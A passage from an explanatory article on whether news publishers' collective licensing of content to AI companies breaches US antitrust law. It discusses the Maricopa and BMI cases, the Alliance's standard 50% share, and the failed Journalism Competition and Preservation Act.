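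These features reduce the antitrust risk without removing it. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors whose participation was voluntary agreed on the maximum fees they would charge certain insured patients. The Supreme Court found this illegal per se. It distinguished the BMI case because the doctors were still selling their own separate services, and the agreement hadn't created a new product.

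A critic could say that the Alliance's members also sell separate products, at a uniform 50% share that their trade association negotiated. Supporters could answer that a searchable collection from many newspapers is worth much more than any one archive, as with the blanket licence. They could add that the 50% share doesn't fix what customers pay, because Bria sets its own prices and other AI companies can still offer publishers different terms. The supporters' argument seems stronger, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. A newspaper would risk much more by agreeing with its competitors on whether to sign.

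Individual contracts would also matter less if the Alliance had negotiated for members who had secretly agreed to act together. In guidance for doctors that has since been withdrawn, federal antitrust agencies considered it safer for a go-between to carry offers to each doctor than to negotiate a price for the whole group. The Alliance did more than carry offers, since it worked out the standard agreement. It says on its licensing page that it developed the licences in response to demand from licensees and publishers, and doesn't mention antitrust law as a reason for their form.

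### The failed attempt at an exemption

The Alliance spent years seeking permission for publishers to bargain more aggressively. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, first introduced in 2018, would have given them a temporary exemption from antitrust law. Under the version that a Senate committee approved in 2022, publishers with no more than 1,500 full-time employees could have negotiated jointly with the largest online platforms and withheld their content together. If the talks failed, they could have gone to arbitration, in which each side makes a final offer and the arbitrators choose one.

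Supporters tried to attach the bill to a defence spending package that December. Meta threatened to remove news from its platforms if the bill passed, and congressional leaders left it out of the package. The committee approved the bill again in 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. Critics, including some digital rights groups, objected that it could make platforms pay just for linking to articles and that much of the money might go to large newspaper chains.

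The exemption would have been of little use against Bria, which is far too small to meet the bill's definition of a platform. It could have helped with Google or Meta, which might struggle if hundreds of newspapers withdrew at once.

The idea of an exemption is still under discussion. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office said collective licensing isn't inherently anticompetitive as long as buyers can still deal directly with owners, and it asked the Justice Department for clearer guidance. The Trump administration has suggested that Congress consider legislation on collective rights systems, but it doesn't want that legislation to decide when AI companies need a licence. Such legislation might allow publishers to bargain together, but they would have much less leverage if the courts found retrieval to be fair use.
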